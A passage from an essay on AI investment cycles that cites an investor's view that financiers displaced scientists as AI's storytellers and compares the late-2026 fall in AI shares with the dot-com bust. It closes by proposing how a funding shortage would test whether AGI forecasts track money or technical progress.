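Cahn also supports the critics, against his own interest as an investor. He says that from 2024 "money people" replaced scientists as the influential people in AI, and that the founders who pitched to him changed from stubborn outsiders to people who were good at "spinning a yarn" and wanted quick money. This is one investor's impression, but it's an unusually direct account of investors' money changing who tells the story. It also suggests that the selection claim, that investors back people who already believe, describes the early years better than the later ones.

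Neither the fall in November nor the earlier rise shows whether the technology works. Many telephone and internet companies went bankrupt after the boom of the late 1990s, but as Croucher points out, demand later caught up with the networks they had built. Their investors were right about the internet and still lost their money. Bitcoin's price, by contrast, rose for years while few people in El Salvador wanted to spend it.

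AI shares had partly recovered by December 1, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026), but fell again on December 4. The second fall had more to do with AI itself. OpenAI's revenue had hardly changed in two months, despite the release of GPT-6.2. Epoch ranks GPT-6.2 Astra as one of the two most capable models it has tested, so a better model evidently doesn't guarantee more sales, at least when rivals have one too.

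Capability can't stay independent of price indefinitely, because developers buy computing power with investors' money. Cahn notes that software companies survived the 2022 downturn by laying off staff, whereas AI start-ups have few staff and spend almost everything on chips. He expects many of these start-ups to raise money at much lower valuations or go bankrupt, and he doubts that venture funds that spent their whole budgets in 2026 will rescue them.

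A long shortage of money would test the critics' argument better than any of the comparisons so far. If founders and investors pushed back their dates for AGI while models kept improving at the same rate, their forecasts would have depended on funding rather than technology. The opposite would be true if they changed the dates only when the rate of progress changed.
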